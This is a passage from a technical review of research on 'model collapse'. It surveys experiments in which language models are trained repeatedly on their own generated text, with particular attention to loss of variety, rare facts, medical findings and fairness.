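Even a good filter has drawbacks. On the Conan Doyle books, a filter that rejected dead ends kept longer contexts available to the model for longer, but the text became more repetitive. Selection also removes failed attempts, so a corpus of finished proofs shows what a proof looks like but little about how people find one.

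### What counts as collapse

People cite many of these theorems as evidence for or against "model collapse", often without meaning the same thing. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight definitions. The theorems support some of them much better than others:

| Definition of collapse | What the theorems show |
|---|---|
| Average error rises disastrously | Possible after many rounds of replacement, but few authors define "disastrously" |
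| Average error rises at all | True of both replacement and accumulation in linear regression |
| Average error grows without limit | True of replacement, false of accumulation |
| Variety shrinks to nothing | True of replacement; accumulation preserves most of the spread of a bell curve |
| Extra data helps less than before | True if generated text lacks the tail or stays wrong in the same way |
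| Distinct groups in the data vanish or merge | True in the end for word counts under replacement, with little theory beyond that |
| Rare items disappear | True of replacement; a bias towards likely words also causes it, more slowly, under accumulation |
| Models produce things absent from the original data | Outside the word-count theorems, in which a program can only lose words |

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled over five rounds of accumulation and then stayed level. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

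When a program repeatedly fits a bell curve under replacement, using only samples from the previous curve each time, the spread shrinks to zero and the expected error grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the error grows because the curve's center drifts away from the true center, not because the tails vanish.

Expected error is an average over all the ways the loop could have gone, and a few runs with enormous errors push it up. In almost every run, the spread shrinks so fast that the center soon stops moving. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by a single chain of models, since developers train only one. By that definition, models trained under replacement usually fail by losing variety, and unlimited error is an artefact of averaging.

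Schaeffer and colleagues also judged the theorems by how well their assumptions fit current practice. Developers do not delete the old web before training a new model, so replacement is unrealistic. Pretraining corpora have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and filters have improved. The researchers therefore expect average error neither to rise disastrously nor to grow without limit. Several of them also worked on the accumulation theorems, so they are partly defending their own results, but the evidence on books and web crawls supports their main point. Old crawls remain available, and the number of new ebooks without AI text has not fallen.

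Other assumptions of the accumulation theorems match practice less well. People generate text at low temperatures, edit it and publish only some of it, so the published text is not a neutral sample of what a model has learned. Developers also discard most of what they collect, so a fixed budget describes their practice better than pure accumulation does. Researchers have simulated training under a fixed budget but have not proved a general theorem about it.

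Schaeffer and colleagues expect real data in the tail to disappear, though they cannot say how much or how fast. Most of the theorems about accumulation concern average error, which a rare fact hardly affects, so a model could lose thousands of rare facts and still stay within the π²/6 limit.

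## Experiments that train models on their own output over several generations

Researchers have also run these loops with real language models. As the theory predicts, the models get steadily worse when each generation's text replaces the old text, but their average loss stays stable when the old text remains in the corpus. The experiments are less informative about variety, which can fall even when the average loss does not rise.

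### The first well-known loop

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) started with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters that Meta had pretrained. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller dataset of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a new dataset of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They ran the whole experiment five times.

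The experiment measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 34 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. Later models, trained only on generated text, did worse by "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", apparently compared with the model that scored 34.

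In a second version, each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. This version used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original articles may not explain the whole difference.

Later models produced more passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, and also some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

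The way the researchers generated text probably made the decline worse. They used beam search, which tracks several promising continuations, in this case five, and looks for the most probable one overall. Like a very low temperature, beam search favors likely wording, and it is known to produce repetitive text. To check whether repetition caused the decline, the researchers penalized it, and perplexity doubled compared with the original setup. But a strong penalty also makes a model choose words to which it assigns low probability, so this test doesn't rule out that beam search contributed to the decline.

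### Replacing old text and keeping it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained a new model from scratch in every generation instead of fine-tuning an existing one. To keep this affordable, they used models of 9 to 126 million parameters and TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of very simple children's stories. Each model then wrote as many new stories as the original collection contained. The table gives the average loss on original stories that the researchers had set aside for testing:

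| Model | 1st model | 4th, accumulation | 4th, replacement | 10th, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

The temperature was 1 in every row except the second. Under replacement, the smallest model's perplexity rose from about 6 to 18 over ten generations, and it wrote sentences such as "When she finished eating it, she tasted it all up." At a temperature of 0.3, perplexity reached about 19,000, so the tenth model could barely predict what came next in an ordinary story. Each model had learned only the most likely wording of the one before and gave nearly everything else a tiny probability.

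When the researchers discarded the old stories but generated a larger batch each generation, as in their theory, the smallest model's loss in the fourth generation was 2.18. This was lower than under ordinary replacement but still well above the first model's loss, so more text alone does not explain the benefit of accumulation.

Under accumulation the loss fell, whereas the theorem for linear regression predicts that the error rises by up to 65 percent. The loss probably fell because the first model had not finished learning. In a test with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss by 0.28 when the models made one pass over the data, but by only 0.12 when they made three. Much of the apparent benefit of generated stories therefore probably came from longer training.

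TinyStories was also an easy test because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even the "original" text, and because stories for small children contain few rare words and facts that later models could lose.

### Training on a fixed amount of text

Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, for ten generations on HelpSteer2, a set of about 12,500 instructions with answers. The 27-billion-parameter version appears to be the largest model in any published experiment of this kind. For all three sizes, the loss on human data rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data and stayed at a reasonable level when the output was added to it.

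With a fixed budget, only about 1,250 of the tenth model's 12,500 examples would come from the original set. As in the researchers' simpler simulations, the loss rose slowly, usually levelled off and ended between the losses of the other two loops. The three loops ranked in the same order when models were pretrained on TinyStories. Kazdan and colleagues published these results as curves without a table of losses, so the gaps between the loops are hard to compare with the figures for the smaller models.

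They also measured how generated examples affect a single round of training by fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter model on many combinations of human and generated examples. With 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 generated ones lowered the loss. With more human examples, adding generated ones almost always raised it. In some cases the model did better when trained on human examples alone than on a mixture containing ten times as many human examples.

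The fixed-budget loop may be the closest of the three to what developers do. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed the published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models and found that developers typically reused datasets from earlier versions and added newly collected text. For example, Microsoft trained Phi-2 on the same code and synthetic textbooks as its predecessor, plus filtered web pages. Developers also train on only part of what they collect, as in the fixed-budget loop.

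The experiments do not closely match how developers train models. Training budgets have grown, which should slow the decline. Developers also select their training data instead of sampling it at random, which could preserve human text or remove it. Vu and colleagues found few details about training data in papers published after 2023, so they have little evidence for the years in which generated text became common.

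### Measuring variety

A model can lose variety with little change in its average loss, because rare tokens contribute little to that average. If a model gives the rarest 1 percent of tokens only a tenth of the probability they should have, its average loss rises by at most 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023. In the TinyStories runs, accumulation lowered the loss by 0.06 to 0.14, so an increase of 0.023 could easily have gone unnoticed.

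Loss also measures how well a model predicts other people's text, which can differ from what it writes. A model may give a reasonable probability to a hundred ways of opening a story and still use the same opening almost every time at a low temperature. Researchers therefore measure the variety of the generated text directly. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, used these measures:

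| Measure | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Number of different words divided by total words | Longer texts score lower |
| Distinct-n | Number of different n-word sequences divided by all such sequences | Nonsense can score well |
| Self-BLEU | Overlap in wording between each sentence and the others | Misses repeated ideas in new words |
| Syntactic diversity | Average distance between diagrams of how the words in each sentence depend on one another | Relies on software to analyze the grammar |
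| Semantic diversity | Average distance between sentences in meaning | Relies on a model to represent the meaning |

For the last measure, a model called an encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two sentences x and y is

1 − cos(x, y)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. The average over all pairs is the semantic diversity. The measures can disagree. "The dog chased the cat" and "The bank refused the loan" have the same structure but very different meanings, while "The cat fled from the dog" is close to the first in meaning but built differently.

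Guo and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family as OPT-125m, for six generations on three tasks: summarizing news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. They trained each model only on the previous model's output. Variety fell consistently on all three tasks, and most sharply on story writing, the most open-ended task. The researchers used perplexity only to check that the texts stayed good enough to compare. They did not treat lower perplexity as better, because unusual or creative wording can raise it.

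They chose to replace the old data because Shumailov and colleagues had concluded that collapse was unavoidable even if old data stayed in the corpus. Later experiments contradicted this conclusion for average loss. Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of diversity measures with accumulated data or a fixed budget, so it is unclear how much keeping the old text would reduce the decline.

### When the random numbers repeat

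Some of the fastest declines in variety may come from the way researchers generate text. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on 2,100 of its own texts per generation. It generated the texts with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. For every possible next token, vLLM divides the token's probability by a random number, then picks the token with the highest result.

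A researcher who wants repeatable results can set a seed, a starting value that determines all the random numbers that follow. If vLLM uses one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same positions. A token that gets a very small number at the twelfth position, which favors it, will appear there in many unrelated texts. The next model trains on these texts and learns to give the token a higher probability. If the researcher uses the same seed again, the token gets the same favorable number and is chosen even more often.

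Liu and Han tested sharing a seed separately from reusing it. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations for one model, StableLM-2-1.6B. In all four cases, the share started at 98 percent or higher.

| | New seeds each generation | Same seeds each generation |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all texts | 95.5% | 15.2% |
| A separate seed for each text | 99.9% | 99.8% |

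Variety collapsed only when all texts shared a seed and every generation reused it. Under those conditions, variety fell to between 4.5 and 38 percent in seven of the eight models, while with independent seeds it stayed at 98 percent or more in all seven. In the worst cases, a single phrase appeared in almost every text. The model had learned the phrase by then, so it still opened 46 percent of the texts when Liu and Han gave each text its own seed again. The effect did not appear in the two models they tested at a temperature of 0.7.

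With independent seeds, five of the models changed slowly, much as theory predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations, although nearly all their four-word sequences were still unique. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, produced jumbled words in the second generation and strings of brackets and punctuation in the third. Text can therefore score high for distinct word sequences even when it is incoherent.

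Repeated texts affect the largest experiment of this kind in the literature. Kazdan and colleagues' script sent vLLM 64 identical empty prompts at a time with a shared seed and requested 64 texts for each prompt. This setup returns the same 64 texts 64 times. In one generation of the released data for the 27-billion-parameter model, three quarters of the examples were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times. If that generation had the usual 12,500 examples, those three quarters contained only about 165 different texts.

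Liu and Han did not estimate how much the duplicates changed the results. The duplicates probably made the decline under replacement look too steep, since each model had so little distinct text to learn from. The finding that accumulation keeps the loss stable is less doubtful, because it held despite the duplicates. Seeds can't explain the repetition that Shumailov and colleagues saw, because they used beam search, which normally involves no random draws. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did use vLLM, but *Break Step* did not cover their seeds.

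### Loops with several models

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) points out that most of these experiments follow one model that trains on its own text. On the web, each new model trains on text from many others. Vu and colleagues studied this case using a setup in which several developers share some public data and also have private data. After the first round, all the developers train their models partly on a common pool of text that those models have written.

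A model can benefit from training on text that other models wrote. If one developer trains its model on a private collection of math problems, that model will write text that reflects them, and other models can learn from the text without seeing the collection. Vu and colleagues found that this exchange of text taught models concepts missing from their original data but also made the models more alike on tasks they shared.

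*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines what happens when one model writes most of the training pool. The experiments used eight models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from six organizations. In each of five generations, the models together wrote 2,100 texts, and Liu and Han fine-tuned every model on the whole pool, starting each time from its original pretrained version. The share written by Microsoft's Phi-2 ranged from an eighth to nine tenths.

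All eight models changed in the same direction. When they contributed equally, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. The texts lost articles and pronouns and often ended in chains of loosely related words. The variety of words within each text rose, and at least 94 percent of each model's four-word sequences remained unique, so the usual measures of word variety again did not reveal the problem.

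Whether the models appeared to become more alike depended on the encoder used to compare their texts. The average distance between models fell by about four fifths over five generations with an encoder designed to compare meanings, but hardly changed with another. The first result fits Vu and colleagues' finding, though texts that have all become rambling in the same way may have similar encodings whatever they are about.

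Phi-2 slowed the other models' change but did not pull them towards its own style, even when it wrote 90 percent of the pool. After five generations, they had changed about as much as the equal-share group had after two or three. Phi-2 itself changed slowly as the main supplier, so its text continued to resemble that of earlier generations. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote half of the pool, the models changed as fast as they had with equal shares. The effect of a dominant supplier therefore depends on the model. The experiment might not show an influence that builds up over time, because every generation started again from the original weights.

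*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* divided the text differently and got a more worrying result. It split a fixed corpus among several models, trained each on its own part, and found that collapse came sooner when fewer models shared the corpus. There, fewer models meant fewer separate lines of descent, whereas all eight of Liu and Han's models stayed in the loop and trained on the same pool.

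Adding human text to the pool slowed the change in the models but did not alter its direction. Liu and Han found that the models changed 20 percent less when people wrote a quarter of the pool, and 42 percent less when people wrote half, than when Phi-2 wrote half and people wrote none. They ran each of these versions only once.

The direction of the change came mainly from the settings for generating text. All the models used penalties for repeating words, and writers repeat function words most. Without the penalties, the base models wrote 302 function words per thousand instead of 211, and the number rose over the next four generations. The models also repeated themselves so much that a filter rejected about half of their texts by the fourth generation.

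### How the experiments differ from practice

The main loops had these designs:

| Experiment | Parameters | Training in each generation | Generations | Text kept from earlier generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | 125 million | Fine-tuning | 9 | None, or 10% of the original |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | 9–126 million | Pretraining from scratch | Up to 10 | None or all |
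| Guo and colleagues | 350 million | Fine-tuning | 6 | None |
| Kazdan and colleagues | 2–27 billion | Fine-tuning | 10 | None, all or a random sample |
| Liu and Han, seeds | 1–4 billion | Fine-tuning | 3–8 | None |
| Liu and Han, several models | 1–3 billion | Fine-tuning | 5–10 | None, though two pools included human text |

In nearly all of these experiments, the new text comes only from models. Most web pages are still written by people, who keep publishing more, so the experiments probably exaggerate how much a new model would decline. Their datasets are also tiny, which makes rare material far more likely to disappear by chance. Liu and Han's 2,100 texts contain at most about 270,000 generated tokens, and a word that makes up one in a million tokens has a 76 percent chance of not appearing in them.

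Fine-tuning and human-written prompts both make the loss look smaller than it would be if a new model had only generated text to learn from. A fine-tuned model starts with what it learned from human text in pretraining, so, unlike a model pretrained from scratch on the generated data, it may retain words or facts that have disappeared from that data. Many of the experiments also use human-written prompts in every generation. Shumailov and colleagues prompted each model with the original Wikipedia text, which kept bringing its output back to the original subjects.

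The effect of model size is uncertain, because a larger model can reduce or amplify the errors it inherits. In the TinyStories runs where generated text replaced the earlier training data, loss rose over four generations by 0.58 for the smallest model and by 0.53 for one 14 times larger. The difference is small, and both models are tiny compared with current ones.

In these experiments, nobody chooses which texts are worth publishing. *Technohybridism* (2026) contrasts such closed loops with society, where people or institutions screen every machine-written contribution before it lasts. People would throw away the list of jackrabbits, so the experiments overstate how much gibberish reaches the next model. But screening is often lax, as shown by the books that still contained ChatGPT's stock phrases. People who prefer familiar writing may also reduce variety further, so the experiments could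 either overstate or understate the loss of variety.

Experiments with a single generator probably exaggerate the loss of variety, because different models leave out different things and people's prompts are far more varied than those in an experiment. Using several models preserves less variety if they share the same tendencies, as Liu and Han's eight models did.

A loop of a few generations may be too short to show damage that builds up slowly, such as the loss of rare items under accumulation. In Liu and Han's equal-share group, however, most of the change in style came in the first five generations. The average distance from the starting point reached 83 on their scale by then and grew by 15 over the next five.

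No published multi-generation experiment seems to have pretrained large models from scratch on a realistic mixture of old text, new human text and output from many models. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily repeat their experiment with larger models and without fine-tuning, but decided against it because of the carbon emissions.

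## What happens to rare facts and minority cases

A model can predict ordinary text well and still give the wrong designer for a particular bridge, because one rare fact hardly changes its average prediction error. Some researchers have therefore tested facts directly. In tests that compared rare facts with common ones, models lost the rare ones first, and the losses were worst after repeated training on generated text with little or no human text. Experiments that tested only general knowledge gave conflicting results on how much models lose.

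### Three ways to lose a fact

A model may be unable to name the bridge's designer for several reasons. The name may be absent from its training corpus. It may be present but not learned, perhaps because only two pages mention it. Or the model may have learned the name but seldom produce it, because it gives a better-known designer a higher probability. Generation settings can make this worse. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that top-p sampling often excludes the right answer to an obscure question.

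A developer can add documents when the training text lacks a fact, repeat the fact when the model failed to learn it, or change the prompt and settings when the model knows the fact but doesn't write it. When each model learns from the previous model's text, one kind of loss leads to another. If a model knows the designer's name but never writes it, the name is missing from the next model's training text.

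When researchers can search the training corpus, this test tells the cases apart:

| Step | Result | What happened to the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Search the corpus for the fact in any wording | No document states it | Absent from the data |
| In new conversations, ask in several wordings and compare the probabilities of the right answer and of similar wrong ones | The right answer does no better than guessing | Present but not learned |
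| Let the model write about the subject many times at its usual settings | The right answer did well in the comparison but rarely appears in the writing | Learned but seldom produced |

A model can guess some answers correctly, so a test of whether it still knows rare facts needs a group of equally rare facts, with invented facts as a control. The test also needs new conversations, because earlier messages alone may cause a wrong answer. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers contradicted a model until it adopted a false answer, then asked again in a new conversation and in different words. "Collapse" in that title refers to the model giving in to pressure, not to an effect of training, but the same probes work for both kinds of collapse.

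### How a model learns a rare fact

In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues linked a model's accuracy on a question to the number of relevant documents in its training data. Badhe and colleagues cite that work as finding that larger models improve mainly on common facts and that rare facts take disproportionately more data to learn. Each mention of a fact adjusts the model slightly, and later adjustments for other patterns can overwrite that change. Repeated mentions restore a common fact, but a fact mentioned only three times may stay lost.

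A model's storage is also limited. It represents more features than it has independent directions to store them in, so the features overlap. According to Badhe and colleagues, frequent patterns occupy the main directions, while rare facts share the remaining ones and are most affected by interference. Allen-Zhu and Li found that junk text in the corpus reduces the number of facts a model of a given size can hold.

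Generated text can therefore do harm even when it is all true. A thousand more pages of ordinary travel advice strengthen patterns the model already has and, in a corpus of fixed size, replace other pages. If a fact is mentioned ten times in such a corpus, and generated pages that never mention it replace 24 percent of the pages, an average of 7.6 mentions will remain.

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) measured learning with invented facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li had done before. Each of 2,000 fictional people lived in one of 50 cities. The training text stated each person's city in 16 wordings, such as "X lives in Y" and "Y is home to X". The 200 best-known people appeared hundreds of times in each corpus, the next 800 a few times and the last 1,000 about once. Le fine-tuned OPT-125m on this text and counted a fact as known if the right city had the highest probability,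 averaged over four wordings.

When trained only on true sentences, the model learned 55 percent of the facts. If it learned the facts about all 1,000 people in the two better-known groups, it learned them for only about 100 of the remaining people. Roughly a third of this last group would be missing from any one corpus by chance, but the model also failed to learn the facts about most of those who were present.

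Every fact in this experiment appeared in the same 16 wordings, so the experiment can't show how many wordings a model needs to learn a fact. One may be too few, because the model could learn to complete that sentence without being able to answer a question about the fact.

### Facts in a loop

Le then ran the invented world through ten generations. Part of each corpus consisted of fresh, true sentences, standing in for human text, and the previous model wrote the rest. In some runs every generation started again from the original pretrained model, and in others it continued from the previous one. The table gives the share of facts the models knew, averaged over the last five generations:

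| Fresh share of each corpus | Restarted, facts fixed | Restarted, a fifth of facts change each generation | Continued, facts fixed | Continued, a fifth of facts change each generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 30% | 19% | 15% | 65% | 40% |
| 50% | 32% | 27% | 81% | 59% |
| 100% | 55% | 52% | – | – |

Accuracy on the best-known people barely declined in the fixed world, so nearly all the loss was in rarer facts. A corpus that is half generated also contains half as many fresh sentences, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from that reduction alone.

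Le did separate the two effects for rare words, using a simple word-counting model and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. A tenth of the usual amount of fresh text contained only 15 percent of the original corpus's rare words. After 12 generations with a tenth of each corpus fresh, the whole corpus contained 49 percent of them, so the generated part preserved many rare words that the fresh part lacked. With no fresh text, 20 percent remained.

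Le describes the process with one equation:

share known next = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × share known now

Here φ is the share of facts that the next model gets from fresh text, σ is the chance that generated text passes on a fact the current model knows, and u is the chance that the fact changes before the next model is trained. If φ is 0.2, σ is 0.5 and u is 0, the share of facts a model knows settles at 33 percent over successive generations. If a fifth of the facts change each generation, it settles at 29 percent. Without any fresh text, it falls to zero.

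Le estimated φ and σ in the fixed world and used them to predict accuracy in the changing one. For restarted models, the predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points for the middle group of facts and 0.9 for the rarest. However, φ combines whether the fresh text contains a fact with whether the model learns it, so the equation predicts how many facts the models lose without identifying the reason.

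The continued models did better because they kept facts from earlier generations, but they also kept outdated ones. When 30 percent of the text was fresh and a fifth of the facts changed, they named a former city for 14 percent of people, while restarted models did so for 5 percent.

On real text, continuing training was worse than restarting. Le trained models on abstracts of language-technology papers, again with 30 percent fresh text. Compared with a model trained only on fresh abstracts, the restarted models gave rare words about 38 percent less probability and common words 19 percent less. The continued models gave rare words 56 percent less. The model had learned many of the abstracts' rare words in pretraining and could gradually forget them, but it had learned nothing about the fictional people.

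### Rare findings in medical records

Hospitals increasingly use language models to draft records, which may later become training data. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated an extreme version of this. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports and had it write as many new ones. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the generated reports alone and repeated the process until the fourth generation.

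By then, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports. Most of the remaining findings were pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts. The vocabulary had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200. When the researchers ran the loop on 1,000 glaucoma records with Qwen3-8B, a much larger model, the vocabulary instead grew from 11,195 words to 37,456. But terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5 percent less frequent, and much of the new vocabulary was unrelated to medicine.

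In a smaller experiment with 5,000 reports per generation, the researchers kept some real reports in the mix. The first model's perplexity on real reports was about 5.4. After four generations, it depended on the real share of the training data:

| Real reports in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| None | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

The model trained on 25 percent real data predicted real reports fairly well, yet its own reports contained only 43 different words. It could hardly have predicted real reports so well without learning many of the words missing from its own, so the real data preserved the model's knowledge of words far better than its use of them.

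Without real reports, increasing the number of generated ones to 25,000 gave a perplexity of 346.6. The researchers conclude that more generated data made performance worse, but the results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

The most alarming figures come from a different model, which wrote reports from X-ray images. Each generation was trained on the same real images, paired with reports written by the previous generation. The share of reports that stated "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3 to 40.3 percent, and detection of critical findings fell from 80 to 8 percent. Some detailed results contradict each other. Detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82 to 30 percent in one analysis and rises from 34 to 95 percent in another, so the overall decline is more trustworthy than any single figure.

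Replacing all human text does not always do this much damage. In Le's loop with OPT-125m on Wikipedia text, 59 percent of the rare words remained after ten generations without fresh text. The two studies use different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something else contributed to the medical result, such as the generation settings or the formulaic style of X-ray reports.

### Fluent answers that are wrong

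In the medical experiments, the generated text became visibly worse, but Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, argue that a model can become less accurate about facts while its text still reads well. They repeatedly fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B on Wikipedia text, of which 25, 50 or 100 percent was generated. After each round, they asked the model 100 questions in each of five subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

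The paper describes three stages of decline. In the first, the model's answers remain accurate and in the right format. In the second, it keeps the format and the confidence but gets more answers wrong. In the third, it stops following instructions, and its accuracy drops to 28 percent or less, close to the 25 percent it would get by guessing. A model trained only on generated text reached the second stage within a few generations, much sooner than one trained on 25 percent generated text.

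When the training text covered general subjects, accuracy on questions about world religions fell by an average of 0.84 percentage points per generation, or about 13 questions in 100 over 15 generations. It fell by 0.05 points per generation, or less than one question in total, when the text was about religion. Even partly generated text may therefore preserve knowledge of the subject it covers, though this result comes from one subject and 100 questions.

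Part of the decline was probably the model failing to produce answers it still knew. When half of the text was generated, accuracy on US history fell to the level of guessing by generation 6 if the prompt included worked examples, but only by generation 8 if it asked for a short answer. Changing the question format could not have restored facts the model had already lost by generation 6. Keisha and colleagues also report average accuracies of 72, 58 and 41 percent for their three question formats, but these do not fit the scale of their graph.

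The paper's main example of a confident error is also unreliable. It is a question about Spanish motives in the Americas, which the model answers in all three versions of the experiment. At generation 0 the model has had no extra training, so its answers should be the same in each version. Yet it gives the right answer with 99.9 percent probability in two versions and a wrong one with 90.7 percent in the third. The question also comes with a historical passage, so it tests reading as well as memory.

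### Minority cases

A rare category can lose its most typical examples even when the number of examples stays the same. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators in a loop on pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare category. After six rounds, more than a fifth of the images still counted as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their proper share. The researchers had added noise to some of the generated images, which turned other items into something like bags and made real bags less typical. A text corpus could likewise keep many pages about a rare disease but lose the standard description of its symptoms.

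They mainly wanted to predict such losses without running the whole loop. They divided the data into common examples, typical rare ones and untypical rare ones, and trained many models on different proportions of each. This showed how a model's output depends on its training data after one generation. They then calculated the probability of every possible mix in the next training set and repeated the calculation for six rounds.

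In the main setup, each training set has 128 examples, and 5 percent of the real data is rare. If 40 of the examples are fresh real ones, there is about a 13 percent chance that none of those 40 is rare, and any rare examples in the training set must then come from the previous model's output. A run counts as a failure if the last model produces typical rare examples less than half as often as they occur in the real data.

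The predicted risk of failure was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average for nine of ten generators of simple two-dimensional data. It was off by 16.4 points for the tenth, because that generator's behavior changed from round to round. Zhang and colleagues did not test text. To apply the method to a web corpus, a developer would first have to decide what counts as rare and be able to recognize it.

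People can be minority cases too, such as men who work as nurses. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 biographies from 28 professions and then on biographies it had generated. In some versions it continued human-written openings of 30 tokens, and in others it saw three complete examples. The researchers then gave it real biographies and asked it to choose between the right profession and a similar one. For each profession, they took the difference between the shares of men and women it classified correctly. The gender gap is the average of the squared differences:

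| Training on generated biographies | Gap at start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | MMLU accuracy, start to round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted, human openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 | 42.1% to 39.1% |
| Restarted, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 42.1% to 37.3% |
| Continued, human openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 | 42.1% to 32.1% |
| Continued, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 | 42.1% to 24.6% |

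The model increasingly associated nurses with women and professors with men. It made errors by relying on these common patterns even though the biography in the prompt contained the relevant facts.

The researchers argue that bias grows before other problems appear. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in all four versions while MMLU accuracy hardly changed. Later rounds are less convincing. In the last row the gap closed again, but by then MMLU accuracy had fallen to chance and the model recognized fewer professions overall. The main results have no margins of error, and the gap sometimes moved by more than four points between rounds.

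Proskurina and colleagues also cite falling perplexity as a sign that the model looked healthy, but they measured it on each round's own training text, which became easier to predict.

### Does the model lose knowledge or only change its confidence?

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, found almost no loss of accuracy in a model trained on its own answers. In each of five rounds, they had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and then trained it on those answers. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions fell from 57.3 to 56.7 percent, or about four fewer right answers.

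The model's confidence changed more. The researchers corrected the original model's confidence to match its accuracy, then applied the same correction to the model after five rounds. Its average confidence was then about five percentage points too high. On the 20 percent of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent. This resembles the second stage that Keisha and colleagues describe, but is much milder.

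Training on a model's own answers does not have to make it more confident. If a program samples answers exactly according to the model's probabilities p, the average adjustment is zero:

Σ p × (change in log p) = change in Σ p = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the pulls towards different answers cancel out on average. This experiment departed from that ideal by training on each answer twice and using top-p sampling. Over four rounds, the model's average uncertainty about its own answers fell by 60 percent. In a single run without either departure, average uncertainty stayed level.

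Higher confidence can make a rare fact less likely to appear even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20 percent and a common mistake 80 percent. If the model then becomes more confident, by as much as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 would make it, the right answer falls to 12 percent. The model gets a multiple-choice question wrong both before and after the change, but in open-ended writing the right answer appears only about 60 percent as often as before.

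The finding about accuracy is also weak evidence about rare facts, because Sumit and colleagues did not sort their questions by rarity. If 30 of the 600 questions were about rare facts and the model got five more of them wrong, total accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point. The questions also gave four options, so a model may recognize an answer that it couldn't recall unaided.

These results differ from the larger losses in other experiments partly because the studies measured different things. Le asked models for specific facts of known frequency, while He and colleagues counted what the models wrote. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues say the research is fragmented because studies use different measures and lack standard tools.

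But different measures can't explain everything, because Proskurina and colleagues also used MMLU and saw accuracy fall by ten points or more in the continued versions. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that a Llama model's benchmark scores fell over six stages of training on generated text with every training method used. Both studies trained models on whole passages, whereas Sumit and colleagues trained theirs on answers of at most 32 tokens, which probably gave it less opportunity to forget other things. The amount of training matters too. In *SynthSentry* (2026), Myakala, Namburi and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from generated text in a small fine-tuning check.

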